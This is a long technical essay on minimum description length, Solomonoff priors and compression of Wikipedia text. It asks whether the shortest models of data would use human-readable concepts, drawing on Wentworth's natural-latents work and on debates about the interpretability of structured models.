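
How fast the model grows with the amount of text depends on how many useful rules there are. Suppose each rule takes 50 bits to state, and the rth most useful rule saves 1/r bits per thousand words. In a text of N thousand words, that rule saves N/r bits, so the shortest model includes about the first N/50 rules. If the savings fall off faster, as 1/r², it includes only about the first √(N/50) rules.

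| Length of text | Rules worth including, savings of 1/r | Rules worth including, savings of 1/r² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million words | 20 | 4 |
| 1 billion words | 20,000 | 141 |
| 1 trillion words | 20 million | 4,472 |

If savings fall as 1/r, the model grows in proportion to the data and reaches a billion bits at a trillion words. It is also hard to shorten without losing accuracy, since for the billion-word text the top 20 rules give only about a third of the savings from all 20,000. If savings fall as 1/r², the top four rules give about 87% of the savings from all 141, so a very short model would be nearly as good. Which pattern text, biology or society follows depends on the data, not on MDL.

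### A billion bytes of Wikipedia

For text, the best evidence comes from attempts to compress enwik9, the first billion bytes of a 2006 copy of English Wikipedia. Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark* ranks programs by the combined size of the compressed file and the decompressor, so storing the text in the decompressor doesn't improve a program's rank. The common compressor gzip reduces the file to 322.6 MB.

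Marcus Hutter funds a prize for compressing the same file within limits on memory and running time. The Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* lists a record of 110.8 MB, set by Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll in September 2024. Tom's Hardware's *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB with self-learning AI transformer* gives a smaller total of 89.35 MB, or about 0.71 bits per byte, for cmix-neif 2.0 in November 2026.

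*Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* (Mahoney, 2006) cites Claude Shannon's 1950 estimate that written English contains about one bit of information per character, which would be 125 MB for a billion characters. Several programs have compressed enwik9 to less than that, though the file also contains markup, which is easier to predict than prose. The programs' totals are upper bounds on K(enwik9), so they do not rule out an undiscovered 10 MB description.

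Large language models compress the text further if one ignores their own size. *Nacrith* (Tacconelli, 2026) reports that Delétang and colleagues compressed enwik9 to 0.664 bits per byte, or 83 MB, with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. But the decompressor needs Chinchilla too, and at two bytes per parameter its weights take 140 GB, 140 times the size of the original file.

| Method | Total for enwik9 |
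|---|---|
| gzip | 322.6 MB |
| Hutter Prize record of 2024 | 110.8 MB |
| cmix-neif 2.0 | 89.35 MB |
| Chinchilla, weights not counted | 83 MB |
| Chinchilla, weights counted | about 140,000 MB |

The 83 MB figure is an upper bound on a conditional complexity, K(text | weights). If Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia, the weights may already contain some of the details in the file. Chinchilla saves about 6 MB per gigabyte compared with cmix-neif, so at that rate the total saving would match the size of its weights after about 22,000 gigabytes of similar text. The amount of text needed would probably be higher, because cmix-neif would also predict better as it processed more text.

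Tacconelli's own compressor uses a much smaller pretrained model. It reduces the first 100 MB of the file to 11.74 MB, again without counting the model's size. It also reached 0.723 bits per byte on a document published after the model's training data ended. The model can't have memorised that document, so it must have learned some general regularities. However, a single document may be unusually easy to predict.

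### A starter model that has to pay for itself

The compressor tufazip, by He, illustrates how this accounting applies to a neural network. It starts with a small pretrained network, which takes 4.33 MB, and builds from it a network of 163 million parameters that keeps learning as it compresses the text. The decompressor starts from the same point and repeats the same learning, so the package doesn't have to include the final weights. The package totals 105.39 MB.

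Tom's Hardware reports two other versions. One had no starter and came to 105.98 MB in total. The other had a larger starter, which predicted the text better and cut the compressed text to 99.17 MB. But its total was higher than the first version's, so the larger starter and the decompressor together must have taken more than 6.8 MB. For a file of this size, the extra knowledge in the larger starter did not save enough to justify its length. On a much smaller scale, the prize submission *cmix-obias* includes 23,002 bytes of pretrained weights, which are worth including only if they save more than that in compressed text.

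Experiments by He also suggest that more text supports a larger model. On the first 100 MB of the file, gains levelled off at about 77 million parameters. On the full file, a network of 188 million parameters did slightly better than one of 267 million. These networks learn as they process the text, so their parameters don't add to the total. The limit probably arises because a larger network needs more text before its predictions improve.

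The same figures limit how many facts the weights can hold. The starter has 34 million parameters in 4.33 MB, or about one bit per parameter. It could store at most 2.3 million of the birth dates in the earlier example, even if it stored nothing else. The decompressor computes the full network's weights from a package of 105.39 MB, so those weights contain at most about 843 million bits of information, or 5.2 bits per parameter. Stored at two bytes each, they would fill 326 MB, about three times the size of the package. A network's shortest description can therefore be much shorter than its parameter count suggests.

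Tufazip's code contains instructions for training a network but few facts about the world. The facts are in the compressed text and, once the program has run for a week, in the network's weights. Similarly, the oak was in the state of the simulated universe but not in its code.

### What the compressors learn

File sizes alone do not show what a compressor has learned. In *The Hutter Prize*, Fraser (2026) asks whether these programs learn syntax, semantics or "just formatting". He also suspects that recent entries fit this one file too closely, which the prize's rules permit.

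Some results from tufazip suggest that dividing text into familiar units doesn't help compress it. Giving Wikipedia's markup its own symbols made compression worse, although people naturally separate markup from prose. A vocabulary of about 4,000 text fragments also worked better than vocabularies of 8,000 and 16,000, which have room for more whole words. This is weak evidence, because a network can represent words and markup internally however its input is divided.

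Other programs do better with parts that people designed. Orav and Knoll's *fx2-cmix*, the 2024 prize winner, uses a dictionary, special handling of Wikipedia's format and a chosen article order. By November 2026, twelve programs ranked above tufazip on Mahoney's benchmark, and all of them combined a neural network with hand-built models. Familiar parts can evidently save more bytes than they add. But because people put them there, their presence does not show that a search for the shortest program would find them.

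### Would a structured model be easier to read?

Some researchers hope to avoid the problem by replacing neural networks with models built from logic or probability, which look much easier to read. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argues in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022) that this appearance is misleading. He describes a small Bayes net in which the season affects both rain and sprinkler use, either of which can wet the pavement, and wet pavement is slippery.

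The network looks clear because its variables have names, but the calculations don't use them. With different names, the same mathematics could describe how the season affects room temperature and exercise, and how these affect sleep. If we replace the names with random strings, the predictions stay the same, but we have to work out what each variable refers to. Wentworth argues that this is the same problem as working out what a neuron responds to, and that we are no better at solving it for Bayes nets than for neural networks. Even if a variable is labeled "tree", we still have to check that it tracks trees. The shortest program has no labels, so the argument applies to it in full.

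A reviewer of the post agrees with its main point but thinks the title goes too far, because a structured model might need far fewer parts than a neural network. A probabilistic program with five unlabelled parameters is easier to read than a neural network with 5,000, but nobody could read a program with a trillion or a network with a quadrillion. The reviewer expects a probabilistic model with human-level abilities to have billions of unlabelled parts.

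Another commenter on Wentworth's post accepts that the difference is mostly one of degree if the structured model is learned from data, as it probably has to be. A further comment points out that logical and probabilistic models can solve any problem that neural networks can, if only because one can build a neural network inside them, but not if a person has to write the whole structure by hand. A model written in logic can therefore be just as hard to read as a network.

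A researcher in probabilistic programming, which represents models as programs that make random choices, defended structured models in the same discussion. The researcher argued that, in practice, designers choose which programs a search may consider, so they understand the pieces of the programs it finds. For instance, a program fitted to a series of measurements might have separate pieces for a trend, a cycle and a sudden change, and language models could suggest names for them. The researcher also cited a game engine, Pixar's rendering software and an epidemic simulator as large models that are useful and fairly readable, even if no one person fully understands any of them.

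A sceptic replied that a model of the whole world would have to cover everything from the usual colour of tyres to the tricks mathematicians use in proofs. The sceptic said it might be a billion times more complicated than one of the researcher's examples, a program that generates handwritten characters. The sceptic agreed that a probabilistic program could match a neural network while using fewer parts, but expected it still to need millions, billions or trillions of them.

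The two sides disagree more about whether a very large model can stay organised than about the number of parts. The game engine shows that a large model can stay organised when people write it for other people to maintain, but not that a search would produce such a model. In the smaller examples, the readable pieces came from the language the designers chose, as they did in Zadrozny's grammar.

### Too long to read or made of unfamiliar parts

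A model can be far too long to read and still consist entirely of familiar concepts. At 1,000 characters a minute, reading enwik9 would take about eight years of full-time work. Yet a reader can understand almost any article in it, and a thousand readers could finish it in a few days. A model of a city that listed every building, bus route and shop would also be very long but made of familiar concepts.

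A very short model may contain no familiar concepts. Suppose a shop records whether each day is busy or quiet for ten years. A program keeps a number z, which starts at 0.3 and becomes 3.9 × z × (1 − z) each day, and it predicts a busy day whenever z is above 0.5. If a program this short got all 3,650 days right, the counting argument would rule out coincidence. We could read the whole program in a minute and still not know what z represented.

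More readers might not help with z, because somebody would have to discover what it refers to, and there may be no word for it. Researchers already face this problem with some features of trained neural networks. A long model made of familiar parts, however, only takes more work to understand. If checking one part took an hour, checking a million would take about 500 years of one person's working time, which a large organisation could supply. Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, similarly argues that a model's complexity does not limit how much understanding it can provide.

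Many weak regularities can make a model hard to understand even when every part has a name. *The Myth of Model Interpretability* (KDnuggets, 2015) discusses linear models, which multiply each input by a weight and add the results. When inputs are correlated, the weight on one depends on which others are present. An input that should raise a prediction can get a negative weight because it corrects for the others. A reader would recognise every input but could not explain what any one weight means. With thousands or millions of inputs, it's not clear that such a model is easier to interpret than a neural network. The "messy" mismatches that worry Christiano and colleagues could involve both this problem and unfamiliar parts.

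To check a particular prediction, a person needs to read only the parts of the model that affect it. A model of the park might have a billion lines, but if only a hundred of them, about the oak's roots, the soil and the wind, determine whether the oak will fall, a person can ignore the rest. A forecast of rents in one street might instead depend on 200,000 named facts, each of which changes it slightly. If a short summary of those facts gave exactly the same forecasts, the shortest program would probably use the summary. A reader could still keep only the facts with the largest effects, but the accuracy lost would depend on how quickly the effects shrink, as it did for the ranked rules.

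## How the choice of programming language and prior changes the answer

A rule that takes 50 bits to state in one programming language might take 5 bits or 5,000 in another. For example, a built-in instruction for drawing an oak would shorten programs that draw oaks. Building human concepts into the language could therefore favor programs that use them, but the invariance theorem limits how much the choice of language can help or hurt.

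### The invariance theorem

Let U and V be two universal machines. Because V can run any program, some program u, called an interpreter, makes V behave like U. If up means u followed by p, then V(up) = U(p) for every program p. When p is the shortest program that prints x on U, up prints x on V, so

K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + length(u).

An interpreter v that makes U behave like V gives the same inequality with the machines swapped. The two complexities of x therefore differ by at most the length of the longer interpreter, and this length does not depend on x.

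The same step works for priors, as Potapov and Rodionov (2013), in *Extending Universal Intelligence Models with Formal Notion of Representation*, show. Each program for x on U becomes a program on V that is length(u) bits longer, which multiplies its weight by 2^(−length(u)). Adding up the weights gives

P_V(x) ≥ 2^(−length(u)) P_U(x).

If a program can compute a sequence exactly, the Solomonoff prior makes only a limited number of mistakes in predicting it. Leike and Hutter (2015) write in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that changing the machine changes this number by at most a constant.

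The constant can be very large in practice. If a hypothesis is 20 bits longer on one machine than on another, it has about a millionth of the weight on the first machine, since 2^20 is 1,048,576. A one-kilobyte interpreter has 8,000 bits, which allows the weights to differ by a factor with more than 2,400 digits. In the earlier example of simulated beings who try to manipulate a predictor, the beings' program was 500 bits shorter than the intended one or 300 bits longer, depending on the assumptions. A change of machine could reverse either result. The shorter of two hypotheses on U is guaranteed to be shorter on V only if the difference in their lengths on U exceeds length(u) + length(v).

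### Grue and gruesome machines

In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) considers a sequence that begins with zeros. A Python program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones, because the second program has to count the zeros. A prior based on Python therefore favours another zero after the first ten. Neth calls a machine "natural" if its prior favours another zero and "gruesome" if its prior favours a one.

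It is easy to build a machine that favors grue-like patterns. Suppose that on a natural machine N, the shortest program for endless zeros has 40 bits. Let machine G print ten zeros and then endless ones whenever its program begins with 1. If the program begins with 0, G runs the rest of it on N. On G, the shortest program for endless zeros has 41 bits, and the shortest program for ten zeros followed by endless ones has 1 bit. Counting only these two programs, G's prior makes a 1 about a trillion times as likely as a 0 after ten zeros.

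An eleventh zero rules out the one-bit program. From then on, G and N make identical predictions, because G gives every program that N can run half the weight N gives it. But we could have built G to switch after ten million zeros instead of ten. Muhlstein (2020), in *The Relativity of Induction*, proves a general version of this point. For any finite data and any finite set of hypotheses that fit them, we can choose a language that ranks those hypotheses in whatever order we like. Rathmanner and Hutter accept that, for any continuation of a short sequence, some machine predicts it, but they argue that the choice of machine stops mattering as the sequence grows. Both claims are true, because enough data will correct a machine fixed in advance, while Muhlstein's result lets us choose the language after seeing the data. However, no machine can favor complex hypotheses in general, because there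 are only finitely many short programs to assign to them.

The word "gruesome" refers to "grue", a term the philosopher Nelson Goodman discussed in 1955. An emerald is grue if it is green and someone has already observed it, or if it is blue and nobody has. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue, but if all emeralds are green, the next one will be green, and if all emeralds are grue, it will be blue. Goodman argued that we can't reject "grue" just because its definition has to mention observation, since that depends on which words we start with. Let "bleen" mean blue and observed, or green and not observed. Someone who starts with "grue" and "bleen" has to define "green" as grue and observed, or bleen and not observed, which is just as complicated.

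David Lewis took this further in his 1983 paper "New Work for a Theory of Universals". For any theory, however complicated, we can define a predicate F that applies to exactly the things in worlds where the theory is true. We can then state the theory as "everything is F", which is as simple as a theory can be. Similarly, we can build a machine with a one-bit instruction that prints the park recording. The shortest program for the recording is then one bit long and contains no concepts, because all the structure is in the machine.

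Lewis concluded that we should compare the simplicity of theories only in a language whose basic predicates stand for natural properties, such as mass and charge. He thought other properties were more natural the shorter the chain of definitions connecting them to the basic ones. By this standard, being an oak is much less natural than being an electron. Even if some properties are objectively natural, as Lewis believed, a language built on them might favour the laws of physics over everyday concepts such as "oak".

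Attempts to pick out a natural machine by mathematics alone have not succeeded. Leike and Hutter call Markus Müller's 2010 attempt remarkable but unsuccessful. Müller imagined moving at random from machine to machine, with a move being more likely if it needs only a short interpreter. A stable distribution of time spent on each machine could measure how natural each one is, but Müller found that none exists. Another idea is to accept only machines that have short interpreters on some reference machine, and on which the reference machine has a short interpreter too. This moves the problem to the choice of reference machine. Muhlstein argues that nothing can single out one language, because whichever language we use as the standard is the simplest by its own measure.

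Like the choice of machine, the choice of how to encode observations as bits is arbitrary, and Neth notes that it also affects predictions. For the park camera, storing each frame as a grid of pixels might favour different variables from storing it as a sum of waves.

### When data cannot correct the prior

Leike and Hutter's main results concern AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI gives every computable environment some weight and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. Leike and Hutter prove that no equivalent of the invariance theorem holds for AIXI, because some universal priors make it behave badly for as long as it runs.

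One such prior scrambles the agent's actions. Suppose the agent cares only about its first m actions, each a 0 or a 1. The machine that defines the prior reads the first m bits of a program as a list of which actions to flip, then runs the rest of the program on an ordinary machine with those actions flipped. Since every list has the same weight, the average outcome is the same whatever the agent does, so AIXI has no reason to prefer any action. This machine is odd because every program on it has more than m bits.

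Their "dogmatic" prior is harder to dismiss. It can be built for any computable policy, meaning a rule that chooses an action after each history, and any small number ε. The prior gives half of its weight to an environment that behaves like the ordinary mixture of all environments while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it. It gives the ordinary mixture itself a weight of ε/2. AIXI then follows the policy as long as it expects doing so to yield an average reward above ε, where the highest possible reward is 1.

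Suppose AIXI earns a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and the policy predicts only every third bit correctly. AIXI will stick to the policy and do worse than guessing by coin toss. It never learns to abandon the policy because, as long as it obeys, both environments predict the same observations and their relative weights do not change. A machine with this prior can be very close to an ordinary one. If ε is 1/1000, an ordinary program needs only about 10 extra bits to run on it.

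The same thing can happen to a predictor that takes no actions. Suppose two programs give the same probability to every frame from the park, but one has a variable for the oak while the other represents the oak as forty patches of texture. Each new frame multiplies both programs' weights by the same number. If the program with the oak variable is 20 bits longer on the chosen machine, it will have about a millionth of the other program's weight, however many frames arrive. So even if different machines converge on the same predictions, they may not agree on an ontology.

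AIXI does better if it explores more. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) reports that Thompson sampling can ease the problem. In Thompson sampling, the agent picks an environment at random according to the current weights and acts for a while as if that environment were the true one. For the park, the equivalent would be to move the camera, cut a branch or add a microphone. This would help only if the two programs predicted different results. If they make the same predictions about every possible observation, no experiment can separate them, and the language determines which is shorter.

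Leike and Hutter don't settle what makes a machine natural or what counts as good performance for a general agent. An agent that explores more can approach the best possible reward on average whichever machine is used, but it may have to take actions that it predicts will be dangerous or greatly reduce its reward.

### Neth's dilemma

Critics of Solomonoff prediction object that its prior depends on the choice of machine and that nobody can compute it. Supporters usually reply to the first objection that all Solomonoff priors eventually give the same predictions, and to the second that people can compute approximations to the prior. Neth argues that these two replies conflict.

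The reply about convergence relies on a 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins. If two priors give zero probability to exactly the same events, then with probability one the largest difference between the probabilities they give to future events shrinks to zero as both are updated on the same data. Solomonoff priors (adjusted so that their probabilities add up to one) meet this condition, because each gives at least a fixed fraction of the weight that any other gives.

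Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that every computable prior, including a computable approximation of an uncomputable one, gives zero probability to some sequence that a program can print. The sequence starts with 0. Each later bit is 1 if the prior, given the bits so far, puts the probability of a 1 below one half, and 0 otherwise. The prior therefore never gives any later bit a probability above one half, so the probability it gives to the whole sequence shrinks to zero. For example, if the prior treats every bit as a fair coin toss, the sequence is all zeros, and the prior still gives the next zero a probability of one half however many zeros have come before.

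A different computable prior can give endless zeros a positive probability. The two priors then disagree about which events have zero probability, so the theorem of Blackwell and Dubins no longer applies. Neth cites a 2018 result by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that, in such cases, at least one of the two priors must give some probability to the two moving towards complete disagreement as they receive the same evidence. One could allow only approximations that agree about zero probabilities, but then all of them would rule out some computable pattern in advance, which the Solomonoff prior was designed to avoid.

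Neth's dilemma is therefore a choice between a prior that nobody can use, whose dependence on the machine fades, and a usable prior, whose dependence on the machine may last forever. The argument shows that convergence isn't guaranteed, though it may still be common. Two teams searching for short programs that reproduce the park recording might never agree even on the next frame if they used different languages, or the same language but different search methods.

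### Averaging over machines

Another response is to avoid choosing a machine. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) gives every universal machine a weight and takes the weighted average of their Solomonoff priors. The weights form a "hyperprior", a prior over priors. After each observed sequence, machines that gave it a higher probability gain weight relative to the others.

Suppose we give half the weight to the natural machine N and half to the gruesome machine G. Ten zeros followed by ones had a weight of 1/2 on G, so they keep a weight of at least 1/4 in the average. Averaging dilutes G's bias without removing it, and the result depends on how much weight we gave G. Young proves that averaging over universal machines is always equivalent to choosing one. Every such average is the same as the Solomonoff prior of some single universal machine, and every Solomonoff prior is the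 same as some such average.

What the method adds is a way to learn from a collection of separate sequences, such as documents, whose order does not matter. Ordinary Solomonoff induction has to treat a collection as one long sequence, which brings in the order of the documents as an extra fact to explain. In Young's version, a prior learned from earlier documents predicts the next one. Suppose one machine generates all the documents and has a weight of h in the hyperprior. The total number of extra bits needed to encode the documents, compared with using that machine from the start, is then less than

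log₂(1/h),

however many documents there are. If h is 2^(−10,000), the loss is below one bit per document after 10,000 documents and below a hundredth of a bit after a million.

Young observes that learning from documents in this way amounts to replacing one universal machine with another that suits the data better. A collection of human writing could therefore move the prior towards a language suited to describing what people write about. But the proof concerns only how well the machines predict. If two machines give the same probabilities to every document, their relative weights don't change from those in the hyperprior, even if only one machine has an instruction for oaks.

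Young's method, like Solomonoff's, is impossible to compute. It also rests on an unproved assumption related to de Finetti's theorem. Under that theorem, a collection whose order does not matter behaves as if someone had first picked a distribution at random and then drawn each item from it independently. Young assumes that when the items are strings and a program can approximate the collection's overall distribution from below, a program can also approximate the distribution of this random choice from below. Others have proved a similar result for real numbers. Young's main concern is that the method treats each program and machine as a single block and compares only outputs. It does not identify modular parts that several programs could reuse, so it does not directly explain where shared concepts would come from.

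### When the shortest program defines a new language

Suppose we write programs in a friendly language that has built-in words for trees, people and weather. Using these words, each day of data from the park takes 100 bits to encode. An unfamiliar set of variables would need only 99 bits a day, but a program has to define them first, and the definitions take 10,000 bits. After n days, the two programs have lengths of

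100n and 99n + 10,000.

| Days of data | Friendly variables | Unfamiliar variables |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100,000 bits | 109,000 bits |
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 bits | 1,000,000 bits |
| 20,000 | 2,000,000 bits | 1,990,000 bits |
| 100,000 | 10,000,000 bits | 9,910,000 bits |

The lengths are equal after 10,000 days, or about 27 years. After that, the shortest program in the friendly language defines the unfamiliar variables and uses them for everything. The change comes much sooner with richer data. If the saving were one bit per frame instead of one bit per day, and a camera took one frame per second, the lengths would be equal in less than three hours.

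A programming language with human-like concepts built in saves a program the 10,000 bits needed to define them. Any alternative concepts that save a fixed number of bits per day of observations eventually make up that difference, so the choice of language can't ensure that a large model uses human-like concepts. This is the invariance theorem applied to vocabularies, with the definitions of the concepts in place of the interpreter.

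Potapov and Rodionov state this more generally. They use "representation" for a program S that turns a short description of each piece of data into the piece itself, so the length of S is counted only once for all the pieces, as the prototype's was for the oaks. If S is a good representation on one machine, then on another machine an interpreter for the first machine, followed by S, can turn the same short descriptions into the same data. They conclude that the choice of machine affects how one builds a representation, but not which model is best for a piece of data once one has an equivalent representation.

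If human concepts save bits, a programming language that lacks them delays their use but does not rule it out. Suppose a language has no built-in variables for trees or people, and describing each day's observations with the variables it does have takes 101 bits. Human-like variables would take 100 bits a day, but defining them takes 50,000 bits. If nothing else does better than 100 bits a day, the shortest program will define and use the human-like variables after 50,000 days, once the daily savings exceed the length of the definitions.

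The language has a lasting effect when two sets of variables need the same number of bits per day. The simplest program will then use whichever set takes fewer bits to define in that language, and more data will not change this. The earlier examples of the two bits and the repeated photographs suggest that such ties may be common. In these cases, a language that gives human-like concepts shorter definitions could lead the simplest program to use them.

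The example also shows that choosing the readable program may sacrifice little accuracy. After 20,000 days, the readable program is only 0.5% longer than the one with unfamiliar variables, and the difference never reaches 1.1%. But 0.5% is 10,000 bits here, so a Solomonoff prior would give the readable program 2^(−10,000) times the weight of the unfamiliar one. A person who wants to understand the park might still find the readable program well worth the extra length.

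### Short to define or easy to understand

In *Research Agenda*, Ruthenis replies that a compressor starting from Python would have to define any new language in short steps, and that readers could follow those steps to understand the language.

In the park example, the bridge is 10,000 bits long, or 1,250 bytes, which is about a page of code. A person could spend a month studying it. Science students do something similar when they learn momentum as mass times velocity and then use it to define force. If the unfamiliar variables were like momentum, Ruthenis would be right that the switch does little harm.

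A search for the shortest program minimises the total length of the definitions, not the difficulty of the hardest one. Suppose one way to define the new variables uses 40 definitions of 250 bits each, and another uses a single 9,500-bit definition that cannot be broken up. The first is easier to follow, but it takes 10,000 bits in total, so the shortest program uses the second.

Ruthenis excludes neural networks from the bridge because their weights take too long to list, but a program can compute weights instead of listing them, as the compressor tufazip does. A new language could similarly be defined by instructions to train a network on the first ten years of data and use its internal features as variables. These instructions might fit on a page, and a reader could understand every line without knowing what any of the features meant. Ruthenis could answer that in a world with a clean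 hierarchy of parts, something shorter than a trained network must exist. That may be true, but the argument would then rely on the structure of the world rather than the length of the weights.

A short interpreter does not make the rest of the program readable. Suppose the shortest model of the world is a billion bits long in an unfamiliar language, and a 10,000-bit Python program can interpret that language. Placing the interpreter in front of the model gives a valid Python program that is almost entirely in the unfamiliar language. Ruthenis describes the overhead of translation as flat, meaning that it depends on the two languages and not on the program. The invariance theorem guarantees this for length, but not for running time, since an interpreter usually adds work to every step, or for the reader's effort, since the reader has to understand what the program does with the new terms.

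A reader may have a correct and simple definition of a term and still not know what it refers to. Water consists of molecules with two hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom, but someone who knew only this definition and the laws of physics would need a long calculation to find out that water is the stuff that falls as rain. The definition is short because water's other properties follow from the laws, and a reader of the program would have to derive those properties or find some other way to recognise water. So K(new variable | Python) may be small even when the translation from the variable to a human concept is slow to compute or hard to find.

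The bridge reply gives good reason to think that people could learn to calculate the new variables. Whether they could also learn what the variables mean depends on what kind of variables save the most bits, and the length of the bridge does not determine that.

### Building human concepts into the prior

Someone who wants human concepts in the result can choose a readable language and also supply a library of definitions without counting its length. Such a library is one way to bias a universal agent towards our world, which Potapov and Rodionov want because an unbiased agent may need an enormous amount of data. Rathmanner and Hutter describe the general method, in which the machine receives background knowledge y as an extra input, so the length of a hypothesis H becomes K(H|y) instead of K(H). This lengthens a hypothesis by at most a small constant, because a program can ignore the library.

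For the same reason, adding a library of human concepts to the programming language barely worsens the fit, but it gives little guarantee that the simplest program will use those concepts. If the familiar variables take 50,000 bits to define without the library, and an unfamiliar set takes 60,000 but saves one bit a day, the unfamiliar set catches up after 10,000 days. With the library, the familiar variables no longer need defining, so catching up takes 60,000 days. It takes less time if the unfamiliar definitions can use the library too. For instance, a definition of "patch of foliage that moves together" could be much shorter when the library already defines leaves and wind.

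Rathmanner and Hutter also suggest placing background knowledge before the observations, as if the predictor had already seen it. One could put an encyclopaedia before the park recording and look for the shortest program that predicts both. This program would have to predict sentences about oaks, so it would probably need something that tracks how people use the word "oak". But it could use that part only for the text and predict the frames with other variables. It would use the same variables for both only if that made the program shorter.

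A prior can be learned from examples. One could train a language model on human-written programs and define the length of a new program as −log₂ of the probability the model gives it. Programs that resemble human code then get shorter descriptions. As long as every program has some probability, enough data can overcome this advantage too. The resemblance may also be superficial. Human programmers name their variables, so a learned prior might favour a program that calls something "oak" whether or not it tracks an oak.

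Any prior that gives unfamiliar variables some weight has the same limitation, because it adds a fixed number of bits to a program's length, however much data there is. To favor the familiar variables in the park example permanently, a prior would need a penalty that grows with the data. An extra two bits for each day on which a program uses unfamiliar variables would be enough, because their total would rise from 99 bits a day to 101. The chosen description would then be about 1% longer than necessary for as long as the recording continues. If the unfamiliar variables saved 30 bits a day, the penalty would have to exceed 30 bits a day, and the model with familiar variables would be much less accurate than the alternative.

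A restricted grammar has a similar effect because it leaves out the unfamiliar variables. Muhlstein points out that a learner who gives some hypotheses zero probability can never discover that this was a mistake, however much data arrive. Suppose a grammar can describe coins only as fair, and the data come from a coin that lands heads nine times in ten. Encoding the data with this grammar takes one bit per toss, when about 0.47 would be enough. The excess is about 531 bits over a thousand tosses and 531,000 over a million, and none of the allowed descriptions reduces it.

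In return for some loss of fit, a fixed vocabulary makes the search much faster. If ten images each have a 20-bit description in a known representation, a search for all ten descriptions at once has to consider 2^200 combinations. Potapov and Rodionov note that if the representation separates the images, each description can be searched for independently, which takes only about ten million trials. A description in unfamiliar variables might need fewer bits, but the search for it might never finish. People might therefore accept the loss of fit even if they did not care about readability.

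Nobody can calculate that loss exactly, but running a general compressor on a readable model's errors can reveal signs of it. If the errors compress by 5%, they contain structure that the model has missed, and people can decide whether to add variables to capture it. If they do not compress, the model may be close to the best possible, or the compressor may be too weak to find what the model missed.

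## When two accurate models must share a concept

Accuracy alone does not ensure that two models contain the same concepts. If it did, the choice of programming language would matter much less. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* describes two people, Alice and Bob, who give roughly the same odds on any bet about a list of numbers. Alice treats the numbers as rolls of one biased die, while Bob uses a large neural network. We can read Bob's network in Alice's terms only if the network contains the die's bias in some form.

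### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, which he set out in 2021, combines three claims:

1. Most physical systems have a short summary that contains nearly everything about them that matters far away. A thermometer across the room responds to the temperature of the air by the window, but the position of any one molecule there makes no difference to it.
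2. Many different kinds of learner find these summaries.
3. The concepts people use every day are among them.

The world could have such summaries even if learners with different senses or goals ignored them. Learners could also agree on the summaries while people used other concepts. For example, "weed" means an unwanted plant, and no summary of the plant alone would include whether anyone wants it.

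As evidence for convergence, *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) notes that babies learn words from a few examples. Three yes-or-no labels can select one meaning from at most eight candidates, so a child who learns "dog" from three examples must have already ruled out almost every other way of sorting things into two groups. The paper also cites similarities between trained neural networks. But children and networks both learn with limited time and memory, whereas a search for the shortest program has no such limits.

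Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner objected in 2023 that Wentworth's theorems did not yet support some of the hypothesis's main claims. The 2025 paper addresses the narrower question of when one model's variable must be a function of another's, and gives only informal reasons to expect that learners will use such variables.

### Mediation and redundancy

Wentworth and Lorell consider two models that give the same probabilities to two parts of the data, X₁ and X₂, such as what the park camera sees at nine o'clock and at ten. Each model explains the data with its own latent variable. A latent Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂ if they are independent given Λ:

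P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).

The bias of a die mediates between its rolls, because someone who knows the bias learns nothing about one roll from another.

A latent is redundant if either part of the data is enough to work it out:

H(Λ | X₁) = 0 and H(Λ | X₂) = 0,

where H(Λ | X₁) is the average number of bits it takes to state Λ to someone who knows X₁. The colour of a bicycle is redundant across small patches of a photograph if every patch shows the paint. A natural latent is one that both mediates and is redundant.

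The paper's first theorem is that a mediator determines every redundant latent. Suppose Bob's latent mediates between X₁ and X₂, and Alice can read the colour of a bicycle from either part. Suppose also that, for some value of Bob's latent, the bicycle is red with probability p and blue with probability 1 − p. Given that value, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so there is a probability of p(1 − p) that X₁ shows red and X₂ shows blue, and the same probability of the reverse. But the two parts never disagree about the colour. It follows that

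2p(1 − p) = 0,

so p is either 0 or 1. Bob's latent therefore fixes the colour, even if nothing in his model looks like a colour.

The theorem also works approximately. Suppose X₁ and X₂ still share ε_med bits of information given Bob's latent, and either part leaves up to ε_red bits of Alice's latent uncertain. Then

H(Alice's latent | Bob's latent) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

If Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of any mediator that Bob might use. If Bob's latent is natural too, each is a function of the other, so the two latents differ only in how they label the same distinctions.

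Wentworth and Lorell then prove that, among latents that mediate, only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob may use X₁ as his latent, since X₁ and X₂ are trivially independent given X₁. Alice's latent is then a function of his only if she can compute it from X₁ alone. Bob may also use X₂, so she must be able to compute her latent from X₂ alone as well, which means it must be redundant. A latent that is not natural may still be a function of the one Bob uses, but Alice cannot know this without examining his model.

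For the park recording, Alice would be a person and Bob would be the shortest program. The person's concept has to be natural, but the program's latent only has to mediate.

### Temperature and coin tosses

Temperature is the paper's standard example. In a gas that has settled to one temperature, X₁ and X₂ are two regions that are far apart and each contain a great many molecules. Measuring either region gives nearly the same temperature, so temperature is approximately redundant. Because the molecules move chaotically, the details of one region reveal almost nothing about the other beyond the temperature. Any latent that mediates between the regions must therefore approximately determine the temperature, even in a model that describes only molecules.

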